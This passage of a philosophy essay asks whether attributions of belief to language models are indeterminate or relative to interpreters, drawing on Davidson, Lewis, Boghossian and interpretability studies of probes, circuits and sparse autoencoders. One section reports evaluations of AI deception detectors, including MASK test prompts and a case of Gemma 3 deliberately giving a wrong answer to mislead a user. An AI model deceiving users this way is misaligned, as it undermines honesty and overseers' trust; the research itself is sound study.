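That would violate supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in one respect without also differing in another. Most philosophers of mind accept some version of the claim that mental differences require physical differences, and Byrne thinks interpretivism promises an elegant defence of one version. An ideal interpreter would interpret two subjects differently only if they or their environments differed physically. Because her judgements match the facts about belief, those facts cannot differ without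 a physical difference either.

Byrne then considers whether indeterminacy undermines this defence. If it is indeterminate whether a subject believes p, perhaps an interpreter may credit one of two physical duplicates with the belief and not the other. He answers that she may not, because she interprets both duplicates as indeterminately believing p. She therefore interprets them alike, and the argument still holds. In the assistant's case, the ideal interpreter reports of each copy that it is indeterminate whether it believes ibuprofen can harm the kidneys.

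Byrne makes this point in a footnote and then sets indeterminacy aside. The point requires an ideal interpreter who sees that both T and G are acceptable and reports the tie. An interpreter who picks T because it is convenient goes beyond what the facts settle, even if her choice is harmless.

Byrne's principle allows only one verdict for both copies and all interpreters, but a relativist could accept a weaker principle. Shagrir's *Supervenience and Anomalism are Compatible* explores a Davidsonian proposal on which supervenience constrains how we apply physical and mental predicates and does not rest on any deeper metaphysical relation. If that constraint only required each interpreter to treat duplicates alike, the doctor could satisfy it by applying T to both copies and the auditor by applying G to both.

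Byrne applies the same thinking to disagreement. Suppose you glimpse a rabbit on a walk, think "a rabbit", and forget it without giving any outward sign. Interpreters who know only how you actually moved may disagree about whether you had the belief. He says that when two acceptable interpreters disagree, the case is indeterminate. He does not consider whether each might be right for herself. But his example also shows that thin evidence can make a belief seem indeterminate. He thinks you definitely had the belief, since you would have reported the rabbit if you had met a hunter. The makers of the medical assistant can often find out what it would have done by running the network again with a different question, so they should be slow to conclude that its beliefs are indeterminate.

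### Two kinds of relativity

Relativism makes a different claim about the doctor and the auditor. In *What is Relativism?*, Boghossian says its core idea is that truths of some kind involve an unexpected relation to a parameter, a factor that can vary. His model is motion. People once thought that the Earth simply moves or simply stays still. In his account, Galileo discovered that things move only relative to a frame of reference, and that no frame is more correct than any other. Claims that the Earth moves are strictly untrue if they mention no frame, and we should replace them with claims that do.

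Interpreters would play the part of frames of reference. On this view, the only real relation is between a system, a proposition and an interpreter, although "believes" seems to relate only the first two. "The assistant believes that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys" is untrue as it stands. The nearest truths are that the assistant believes this relative to the doctor and does not believe it relative to the auditor. Boghossian includes the condition that no frame is privileged because otherwise someone who relativised all motion to the centre of the Earth would count as a relativist.

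The replacement claims are unsatisfactory because nobody disputes them. The auditor can agree that the assistant has the belief relative to the doctor. In *Three Kinds of Relativism*, Boghossian raises this problem for relativism about morality. If we may say only that slavery is wrong relative to a certain moral code, we are describing what follows from the code, and both defenders and opponents of slavery could agree with us. Relativism about belief is slightly better off, since whether T does best by the doctor's standards also depends on how the assistant behaves, but it still leaves the doctor and the auditor with nothing to argue about.

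Assessment-sensitivity is an attempt to preserve the disagreement. *Making Sense of Relative Truth* (MacFarlane 2005) calls a sentence or proposition assessment-sensitive if its truth may vary with the context of assessment as well as the context of use. The context of use is the situation in which someone makes a claim, and the context of assessment is the situation in which someone judges it. *Can we make sense of MacFarlane's relative truth?* (2017) points out that these are roles rather than two kinds of situation, and a speaker who makes an assertion occupies both.

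Wright (2008), in *Fear of Relativism*, recalls Lewis's view that "It is raining" is true or false only given a place, although the sentence doesn't refer to any place. Normally the place is wherever the speaker is. Assessment-relativism adds a factor that varies with who is judging the claim, so the speaker's situation doesn't settle it. The doctor then affirms the same proposition that the auditor denies, and it is true by her standards and false by his.

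The difference appears when a speaker changes her mind. Suppose the doctor claims on Monday that the assistant has the belief, but adopts the auditor's standards by Friday. If her claim is assessment-sensitive, she should now call it false. On a milder view, non-indexical contextualism, the standards she held when she made the claim decide whether it was true, so on Friday she can still say that she spoke truly on Monday. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, notes that this view lets both parties to a dispute speak truly and comes close to the popular idea of "your truth" and "my truth". MacFarlane does not regard it as properly relativist, and in a later book he draws the important line between views that let truth vary with the context of assessment and views that do not.

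The table applies all four descriptions to the doctor's claim that the assistant believes p, where p is that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys.

| | Is the flat claim true? | Does the dispute have a winner? | Can both be right? | Does belief depend only on the model and its surroundings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdetermination | True or false, but the evidence does not show which | Yes, perhaps an unknown one | No | Yes |
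| Indeterminacy | Neither determinately true nor determinately false | No | No, neither is determinately right | Yes |
| Relativity to a parameter | No, it leaves out the interpreter | No, once each names an interpreter they agree | Yes, if each names an interpreter | No, it depends on the interpreter too |
| Assessment-sensitivity | True by the doctor's standards, false by the auditor's | A different one for each assessor | Not by any single set of standards | No, it depends on the assessor's standards too |

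The four descriptions also differ in what the doctor should do once she has learned that T and G are tied. If the problem is underdetermination, she should be less confident and look for more evidence. If it is indeterminacy, she and the auditor should both withdraw their claims. If it is relativity to a parameter, she should add "relative to me" to her claim. Only assessment-sensitivity allows her to keep making the claim unchanged and keep calling the auditor wrong, while admitting that she is wrong by his standards. Boghossian, in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*, doubts that anyone can combine these attitudes. He agrees with Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva that relativist views always fail either to preserve genuine disagreement or to make sense of the idea that both opinions are equally valid.

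Curry recommends a view he calls the "intersubjective indeterminacy" of belief, but it is a form of relativity in the sense used here.

### Disagreement about which interpretations are acceptable

An interpretationist who prefers indeterminacy to relativity relies heavily on the idea of an "acceptable" interpretation. The relativist can ask who decides which ones are acceptable, and point out that interpreters may disagree about that too.

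The scores from the earlier example show how this could happen. T had 8 points for charity and 6 for simplicity, and G had 6 for charity and 8 for simplicity. If charity has weight w and simplicity has weight 1 − w, T scores 8w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 2w, and G scores 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w. T scores higher whenever w is more than one half. Now suppose no exact weight is correct, but some range of weights is permissible, and an interpretation is acceptable if it scores highest on at least one permissible weight.

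The doctor thinks that charity should count for between 55 and 70 per cent. T wins throughout that range, so she concludes that the assistant determinately believes that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys. The auditor thinks the permissible range is 40 to 60 per cent. T wins in part of that range and G in the rest, so he concludes that it is indeterminate whether the assistant has the belief. A colleague who permits only 30 to 45 per cent will conclude that the assistant determinately lacks the belief. If none of them is mistaken, there is relativity again, this time about whether the assistant determinately has the belief. It affects beliefs as well as the theory of belief, because the supervaluational rule defines determinate belief in terms of acceptability.

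One reply is that when interpreters disagree, at least one of them is mistaken. For Lewis, the constraints on interpretation are part of what belief is, so interpreters can be as wrong about them as about anything else. This would stop the regress immediately. But Lewis gave no weights for his six constraints, so a realist who replies this way has to explain what fixes the range of permissible weights. The answer needn't be precise. It would be enough to rule out some weights for everyone, such as giving charity no weight at all, which would also rule out some interpretations for everyone. This might still permit both the doctor's range and the auditor's.

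The interpretationist can also reply by applying the supervaluational rule again. If both ranges are acceptable, then it is indeterminate whether the assistant determinately has the belief. The relativist can ask which ranges are acceptable, and the interpretationist can give the same kind of answer at the next level, without end. Vague words behave similarly. There is no sharp line between men who are definitely bald and borderline cases, and few people infer from this that baldness is relative to the observer. So the regress is not obviously vicious, and at every level the interpretationist can offer a verdict that is meant to hold for everyone. But at every level the interpretationist also relies on a standard of acceptability not yet defended. The reply shows that the disagreement can be coherently described as indeterminacy at each level, but the relativist can claim the same for her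 own description.

A more modest reply relies on what the doctor and the auditor agree on. However they set the range, they both reject an interpretation that makes no predictions in advance, and T and G both attribute beliefs to the assistant. If every defensible standard permits only T, only G or both, then on all of those standards the assistant determinately has beliefs and determinately does not believe that ibuprofen is harmless to the kidneys. These results hold regardless of the dispute over weights, but they don't settle whether the assistant has the belief that the doctor and the auditor were arguing about.

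The disagreement between the doctor and the auditor is also not enough to establish relativity about ranges of weights. The relativist has to show that no range is more correct than the doctor's or the auditor's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* takes from Boghossian a version of relativism about justification that includes a similar claim as a separate thesis, namely that no facts make one system of standards more correct than any other.

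The relativist also has to decide whose standards count. Boghossian's general template for relativism allows constraints on the parameter, and he observes that fewer constraints make the relativism more extreme. With none, Dennett's lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world relative to anyone who interprets it that way, a result few relativists would want. If the relativist admits only competent interpreters, her test of competence applies to everybody, and the interpretationist can use it too. An interpretation will then be acceptable if and only if some competent interpreter would settle on it, and the assistant will determinately believe whatever all the acceptable interpretations attribute to it. If the relativist makes competence relative as well, her theory faces the regress that she raised against indeterminacy.

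This last reply removes the advantage that the relativist hoped to gain by moving up a level, though it doesn't prove that belief is indeterminate rather than relative. Both sides can start from the same group of competent interpreters, with the same disagreements among them. They differ over what the doctor is entitled to say when she finds that an equally competent auditor prefers G. The relativist lets her keep attributing the belief about kidneys, at least relative to herself, but has to accept that two identical copies of the assistant can have different beliefs when different people interpret them. The defender of indeterminacy gives both copies the same beliefs, but asks the doctor to stop claiming that either believes ibuprofen can harm the kidneys.

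## How interpretations of the same model come apart in practice

The doctor, the auditor and the tie between T and G are hypothetical. People who interpret real language models can study what a model writes and what happens inside the network as it writes, and competent researchers have reached conflicting interpretations from both kinds of evidence. Some of these conflicts come from missing evidence, so they give the relativism objection little support. Others arise because researchers weigh the criteria differently or disagree about what a belief is.

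### Reading beliefs and goals from behaviour

A deception detector is a method for telling when an AI system is trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three Google DeepMind researchers, argues that we do not have such examples yet, because every label depends on what the model believes and wants.

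The researchers judge attributions of belief by how well they predict behaviour, as Dennett does. If we know two out of someone's beliefs, desires and actions, we can usually guess the third. When a dog creeps towards an unattended sandwich, we assume it wants food and infer that it believes the sandwich is food. With a language model we see only the actions, and its desires are as uncertain as its beliefs, so an interpreter can keep her view of one by changing her view of the other.

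Training reduces a model's training loss, a measure of its error, but this doesn't show that the model wants to reduce it. The paper compares attributing that goal to the model with saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Evolution selected for fitness, but we don't expect animals to think about it. The same doubt applies to G, since the fact that graders' scores shaped the medical assistant doesn't show that it wants good scores.

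Chat models also lack a clear distinction between acting and speaking. If a man says the ice is safe but then walks around the pond, we can tell from his detour what he really believes. If a model that only converses contradicts itself, interpreters have no other behavior that could show which statement it believes.

MASK, a test of how readily models lie, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The prompt mentions an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President then asks whether the documents are still secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and added descriptions of its rigid posture and steady gaze. By MASK's procedure the answer is dishonest, because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. The DeepMind researchers suspect that Gemini was writing fiction and had no intention of fooling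 anyone. (They note that MASK's makers designed it to measure a model's overall tendency to lie, and not necessarily to label single answers.)

They have some evidence for this. They asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to turn up in real use, and most of the models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Telling Gemini it could stop role-playing almost always got it to give its real identity. But asking a model whether a prompt is realistic may itself raise a doubt that played no part in the original answer.

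Another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and it was then very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. The researchers think it more likely that the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself than that Gemini was obeying the prompt, because telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A false statement may therefore be a lie, a line of fiction or an honest mistake, depending on which beliefs we attribute to the model.

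Interpreters can also disagree about a model's goals. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about a virus, claimed that the right answer would help him make a weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3, another Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. It may have wanted to refuse while still obeying the instruction to give a letter, or it may have wanted to deceive him but been unable to stop itself from adding the explanation. The researchers find the first interpretation more likely, since a model trying to deceive him would probably not tell him so. Someone who prefers the second has to treat the explanation as a lapse, much as a defender of G treats the 50 true answers that contradict the textbook.

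Further questions could settle many of these cases, so the disagreement is largely due to missing evidence. But part of it concerns what belief is. Gemini drops the secret agent role when someone invites it to, but nobody did so in the original conversation. The paper leaves open whether Gemini already disbelieved the story at that point. Two interpreters could know how Gemini would respond to every possible question and still disagree about whether it did.

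The paper questions whether there is a deeper truth about exactly what a system believes when the candidates are close variants, such as believing that a keycard is on the bed or just somewhere in the bedroom. Lying, writing fiction and being mistaken differ much more, and the paper does not deny that something could decide between them.

### Four standards for a belief inside the network

Since a model's behaviour is limited evidence, researchers can look inside the network instead. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the usual ways of measuring belief do not carry over to language models. Economists can give people a reason to report what they really think by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money. However, researchers can inspect and alter every number in the network, which nobody can do with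 a brain.

The tool for this is a probe, a small separate model that takes some of the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) and classifies them. To look for beliefs, researchers feed the network sentences that they know to be true or false and train the probe to tell from the activations alone which are which. If the probe succeeds, the network may contain an internal marker of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that such a marker should meet before we call it belief-like:

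- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and stays the same when we reword a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: we can read it in the same way across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to work out what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single standard is enough. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes for accuracy, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none containing "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences in earlier work, accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is close to guessing. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself.

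Adding negations is easy, but other confusions are harder to remove. Any test set has to consist of settled facts, so its true sentences are also the ones that most Westerners believe and that are easy to check online. A probe may therefore score well by detecting any of these properties. Requiring coherence does not solve the problem, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent.

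A probe trained on the medical assistant could likewise fail to distinguish truth from agreement with the textbook. The 100 questions the textbook gets wrong would separate the two, provided someone knows which questions those are. The doctor does, so she and the auditor could close this gap in evidence too. The gap is harder to close with real models, because we would most like to know what they believe about contested questions, which have no agreed answers for training or testing a probe.

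Researchers can test whether an assistant uses a state by altering the assistant's activations. Suppose they find a state that marks the sentence about ibuprofen as true, switch it to mark the sentence as false, and see the assistant drop its warning. The assistant was evidently using the state, but T and G both predict this result. On T, the assistant no longer believes that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, and on G, it no longer believes that graders accept the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein also note that we cannot predict how a model will use a belief without knowing what it is trying to do, because true beliefs help it both to inform people and to deceive them.

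The four standards also leave room for competent interpreters with the same evidence to disagree. A marker can meet each standard more or less fully, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how to weigh the standards against each other. Their choice of accuracy as a standard is also debatable. They considered requiring only that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, which they say is closer to Lewis's principle of charity, but they chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models perform well. Suppose the medical assistant had learned all its medicine from the faulty textbook. An interpreter who looks for reasonable beliefs would expect it to believe the textbook's mistakes, but one who looks for accurate beliefs would treat those mistakes as evidence that she had not found a belief about medicine at all.

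Uniformity depends more obviously on the interpreter. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement and say that how a representation satisfies it depends on the methods we have. They report weak evidence against uniformity in current models, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in the network's activations that separates true from false could differ between positive and negative statements about cities. If no internal representation meets their standards, Herrmann and Levinstein would find it much less helpful to say that models have beliefs. The deception-detector paper, by contrast, treats an explicit internal representation as unnecessary for belief. So the two groups could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it has beliefs. They would be using different concepts of belief, and a realist could say that each group is right about its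 own concept.

### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding the algorithm it carries out. A full explanation also identifies the parts of the network that perform each step. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation.

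The networks studied were small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second or the second is 1 without the first. These methods always give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

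The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that give the right outputs on their own. They then worked out which logical operation each neuron in a circuit could be performing. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons whose states matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the matching neurons, then compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with 159 perfect matches altogether.

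Enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. But training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model is far larger than these networks but also does far more, so it is hard to tell from these results how many explanations it would have. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to large models, but say that anyone who thinks it disappears should show why.

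Many of the rival explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons. That matters little to an interpretationist, whose theory does not require any particular internal state to be the belief. The more relevant finding is that two different algorithms fitted the same network perfectly. But no two interpreters disagreed in this study, because one team found all the explanations using one set of criteria, much as the doctor and the auditor discover that T and G are tied when they exchange files. The result is therefore better evidence for underdetermination or indeterminacy than for relativity. A relativist would need a further reason to say that each explanation is true for whoever chooses it.

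Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could adopt stricter criteria, or accept several explanations if each is good enough for predicting and controlling the network. In their experiments, preferring simpler explanations still left more than one. They also doubt that one extra neuron justifies rejecting an entirely different algorithm.

### How complicated a translation may be

To match an algorithm to a network, researchers need an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's steps. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a step in the algorithm always leads to the same output as making the corresponding change in the network. Most researchers allow only linear maps, roughly those that rotate the activations without bending them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what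 happens without this restriction.

One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Their proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which determines whether the giver was named first or second. It then answers with the other name. To test a map, they ran the network on this sentence but replaced the part of its state that supposedly stored the result of that step with the same part from a run on a sentence in which the giver was named first. If the map is right, the network should answer "Kristi". The map's score is the proportion of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

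With flexible non-linear maps, the score reached 100 per cent even on untrained language models with random weights. The researchers could also match the algorithm to small trained models that never learned to do the task, though less perfectly. They proved that for any algorithm and any network, some map will match the two, under assumptions that include the network solving the task and no layer losing information about the input. With linear maps, by contrast, the score on the largest model tested came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

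A perfect score on a random network reflects the map's flexibility, because the network does not do the task. Similarly, in Dennett's lectern example, the interpreter chooses a belief and a desire to fit what she already knows. Any competent interpreter can reject such explanations, so the study doesn't show that all interpretations of a network are equally good.

It is harder to say how complicated a map may be. According to Sutter and colleagues, once we drop the restriction to linear maps, we have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. But the restriction rests on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and they cite strong evidence that networks store some of it non-linearly. Suppose one researcher permits only linear maps and another permits slightly more complicated ones. They may reach different conclusions about which algorithm a network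 carries out, although they have the same evidence and neither has made an obvious mistake. Of the disagreements described here, this is the most like the one between the doctor and the auditor over how much simplicity should count.

The researchers could try to settle the matter by testing their maps on new cases, since the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on inputs it was not built for. The test would have to be more demanding than scoring maps on examples kept out of training, because Sutter and colleagues did that and the flexible maps still did very well on random networks. In the sentence task, the choice of map also mattered less as the network's training went on, since simpler maps came to fit as well. So researchers with different standards may still agree about a network that does its task well.

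### Dictionaries of features

Individual neurons are difficult to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first network's activations in terms of a large dictionary of features. If h is the list of activations at some point in the network, the autoencoder approximates it as

h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + z₃e₃ + ...

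Here b is a constant, each e is the direction for one feature, and each z measures how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing h accurately while keeping nearly all the z's at zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text passages where it is active.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether repeating this process produces the same dictionary. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired off the features of the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its directions were less than about 45 degrees apart. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42 per cent of the features were shared, compared with only 30 per cent on the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000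 features. Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite previous work in which more than 90 per cent of features were shared. They point out that this work used smaller dictionaries and a different type of autoencoder, which also gave more overlap in their own tests. Two autoencoders can reproduce the activations equally well using different features, so good performance does not guarantee reproducible features, a point also made in the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

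The strongest evidence of agreement comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their main experiment, they trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, and checked how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. Most features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

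The unstable features also mattered less. The researchers removed some of the stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features worsened both the reconstruction of the activations and the prediction of the next word much more. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation and word fragments. Together, they covered much the same region of the network's activations in each run, even though their individual directions differed.

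This makes the disagreement between seeds look less serious, though it does not refute Paulo and Belrose, who found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. The disagreement is also unusual, because the two runs use the same model weights, data and criteria, and differ only by chance. It is more natural to conclude that neither dictionary is uniquely correct than that a feature exists relative to a seed.

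By contrast, researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same models, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2. They illustrate one effect with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination. The larger dictionary describes a blue square with one feature instead of two, and training rewards using fewer features. The researchers found the same pattern when they broke down the features of a large dictionary. A feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, combined features related to science, fame and Germany, among others.

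Larger dictionaries also contained features that the smaller ones had missed, such as one for the phrase "make sure". Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic features, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task. This recalls the relativist picture that Dennett described, on which the answer depends on what you are interested in. But dictionaries of different sizes need not contradict each other. Someone with features for "blue" and "square" can describe everything that someone with a feature for "blue square" can. And when a small dictionary misses a feature, its user lacks some of the evidence about the network.

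### From features to beliefs

Interpreters can describe a network's parts differently and still attribute the same beliefs to it. Suppose the doctor and the auditor each train an autoencoder on the medical assistant. One autoencoder has a single feature for kidney damage, and the other has separate features for kidneys and harm. The doctor and the auditor could still agree that the assistant believes ibuprofen can harm the kidneys. Similarly, two people may use different algorithms to multiply 19 by 6 and both believe that the answer is 114.

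Interpreters can also agree on the features and disagree about the beliefs. Suppose both dictionaries contain a feature that is active whenever the assistant gives an answer it was rewarded for. The doctor labels it "true" and the auditor labels it "accepted by graders". Most of the examples they look at will fit both labels. They would then disagree about what the feature represents, even if every autoencoder found it. So reproducible features would not be enough to settle whether T or G is correct, and a failure to reproduce them does not by itself show that the two interpretations are equally good.

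These studies also test current methods, whereas the relativism objection has to hold even for interpreters who make no errors and have all the relevant evidence. An ideal interpreter could compare every seed, dictionary and circuit, as Gerasimov and colleagues began to do with their 96 runs, and some disagreements would probably disappear. But she could not learn from more runs how complicated an alignment map is allowed to be, or whether to expect the model's beliefs to be accurate or merely reasonable.

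## Propositions as a measuring scale for belief

Two thermometers in a room can read 20 and 68 and both be right about the same temperature, because one shows degrees Celsius and the other shows degrees Fahrenheit. Some philosophers think that interpreters of a mind can differ in the same harmless way. On their view, we use propositions to keep track of beliefs as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures, so the doctor and the auditor may be describing one state of the medical assistant on two scales. That would answer premise 4 of the relativism objection, because T and G would only look incompatible.

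Matthews (2011), in *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes*, traces the comparison to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Churchland, Field, Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson began to argue for it.

### What a change of scale leaves alone

Terms from measurement theory make the comparison more precise. A representation theorem is a proof that if the relations among some things meet certain conditions, numbers can represent those relations. For weight, one condition is that if A is heavier than B and B is heavier than C, then A is heavier than C. A uniqueness theorem is a proof of which changes to the numbers would still leave them representing the same relations. These changes are called the permissible transformations of the scale.

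To convert Celsius into Fahrenheit, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32. More generally, we can change the scale by multiplying every reading by the same positive number and adding the same amount to each. Suppose it is 10°C on Monday, 20°C on Tuesday and 25°C on Wednesday.

| Claim | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Survives the change of scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday was warmer than Monday | 20 is more than 10 | 68 is more than 50 | Yes |
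| Wednesday's rise was half of Tuesday's | 5 is half of 10 | 9 is half of 18 | Yes |
| Tuesday was twice as warm as Monday | 20 is twice 10 | 68 is not twice 50 | No |

A temperature claim is about the weather if it stays true under every permissible transformation of the scale. The claim that Tuesday was twice as warm as another day fails this test because its truth depends on where the scale puts its zero.

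We have less freedom with weight, since we may multiply all the numbers by the same amount but not add the same amount to them. In an example from Davidson's *What is Present to the Mind?*, a pound in the time of William I weighed as much as 12 ounces, an ounce as much as 20 pennies, and a penny as much as 32 grains of wheat, so a pound weighed as much as 7,680 grains. We could state every fact about weight by comparing things with one another like this, but numbers are more convenient. Using them doesn't commit us to the view that a number is part of the heavy thing. Only the ratios between the numbers matter, so we can choose the unit. A stone that is twice as heavy as a brick in grams is also twice as heavy in pounds.

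### Sentences in place of numbers

Davidson thinks that we keep track of other people's beliefs with our own sentences. When the doctor says that the assistant believes ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, she relates the assistant to one of her own sentences. Sentences suit this job because, like beliefs, they can be true or false and can entail or support one another. But the believer need not know the sentence. Someone who speaks no English can believe that Naples is north of San Francisco, and Quine, who held that cats have beliefs, saw no reason to suppose that a cat knows the sentence "food's on".

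Matthews (2007) develops the comparison at book length in *The measure of mind*. He opposes the widespread view that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to an explicit representation in one's head. He informally sketches a representation theorem for attitudes and discusses uniqueness, which here is the question of when two people have attributed the same attitude.

Two interpreters can attribute the same belief in different words, as when an English speaker and a French speaker each say what Paul believes. Davidson compares this to weighing a diamond in carats or in ounces. He applies the same point to the indeterminacy of interpretation. John Searle had found it incomprehensible that two quite different interpretations of one thought could both be correct, and Jerry Fodor believed that indeterminacy threatened the reality of attitudes. Davidson thinks both made the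 same mistake, which is like treating being a yard long and being 36 inches long as two different features of a yardstick.

In *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, Davidson says that equally good interpretations of an agent are no more incompatible than measurements of a weight in pounds and in kilos. He accepts that nothing singles out one interpretation, but denies that the acceptable ones conflict. The relativist needs them to conflict, but two people who report the same weight in different units do not disagree.

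### Are T and G two scales?

Two interpretations differ only in scale if a permissible transformation carries the whole of one into the other. Matching a few readings is not enough. Suppose a Celsius thermometer shows 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and another thermometer shows 32 and 212. A permissible transformation can connect any two such pairs of readings, provided both thermometers rank the ice below the boiling water. A further reading is needed to test whether they differ only in scale. When the Celsius thermometer shows 37, the other should show 98.6. If it shows 110 instead, the disagreement is not just one of scale, and at least one thermometer is faulty.

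We also need to limit which transformations we allow before comparing the interpretations. If we allowed any translation, we could match almost any interpretation to any other, much as flexible alignment maps matched an algorithm to untrained networks.

A change of scale never changes a prediction. For example, the forecast that a pond will freeze at 0°C is the same as the forecast that it will freeze at 32°F. T and G are not rescalings of each other, because they predict different answers to the 100 questions that the textbook gets wrong. We could try to turn T into G by replacing every medical proposition with the proposition that graders accept the sentence expressing it, and the desire to inform patients with the desire to give accepted answers. The belief that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys would then become the belief that graders accept the sentence about ibuprofen. But this replacement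 changes the predictions, so it is not a change of scale. T and G score equally well overall, but two thermometers that are wrong on different days might also do so without being rescalings of each other. Premise 4 therefore still stands in the case of T and G.

Someone could try to reconcile T and G by revising T so that the assistant wants to inform patients and believes that whatever the graders accept about medicine is true. The assistant would then give the textbook's answers, and change them if it learned that the graders had changed theirs, just as G predicts. But if it repeats one of the textbook's mistakes, the revised T attributes to it a false belief about medicine, while G attributes only a true belief about graders.

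Davidson holds that we identify a belief by uttering a sentence with the same truth conditions, one that is true in exactly the circumstances in which the belief is true. A sentence about kidneys and a sentence about graders can't both identify the same belief in this way, since either could be true while the other was false. By Davidson's own standard, then, even the revised T is not G expressed on another scale.

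Curry reports that Davidson makes a related comparison between attitudes and temperature. Whether it is below freezing has the same correct answer on any scale, and on Davidson's view so does whether someone has a certain attitude. T and G disagree about whether the assistant has any beliefs about kidneys. This seems to be a question of the same kind, in which case a change of scale would not reconcile them. It would not reconcile the priest and the deacon either, since Curry describes their attributions as contradictory. William Child and Ian Hacking have doubted that the indeterminacy in Davidson's theory is as superficial as the comparison with temperature suggests.

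### The same preferences with different beliefs

Decision theory, which studies how beliefs and desires bear on choice, provides a case with theorems. Richard Jeffrey's version gives each proposition two numbers. Its probability measures how strongly the agent believes it, and its desirability measures how much the agent would welcome the news that it is true. If a proposition could be true in several ways, its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those ways, weighted by their probabilities. Of two propositions, the agent prefers the one with the higher desirability.

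Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then there are probabilities and desirabilities that represent them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, note that both Lewis and Davidson relied on it. But the theorem leaves more freedom than the theory of temperature does. Given one suitable pair of functions, P for probability and des for desirability, we can construct another:

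P′ = P(c·des + d)

des′ = (a·des + b)/(c·des + d)

Here a, b, c and d are constants, and ad − bc must be positive. The expression c·des + d must be positive for every proposition with a probability above zero. It must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1.

Suppose the doctor and a nurse both accept T and agree about everything the assistant prefers. Let X be the proposition that the patient stops taking ibuprofen. The doctor says that the assistant gives X and not-X a probability of 0.5 each, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. The nurse applies the transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1:

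- For X, the probability becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the desirability becomes 1/1.5 = 2/3.
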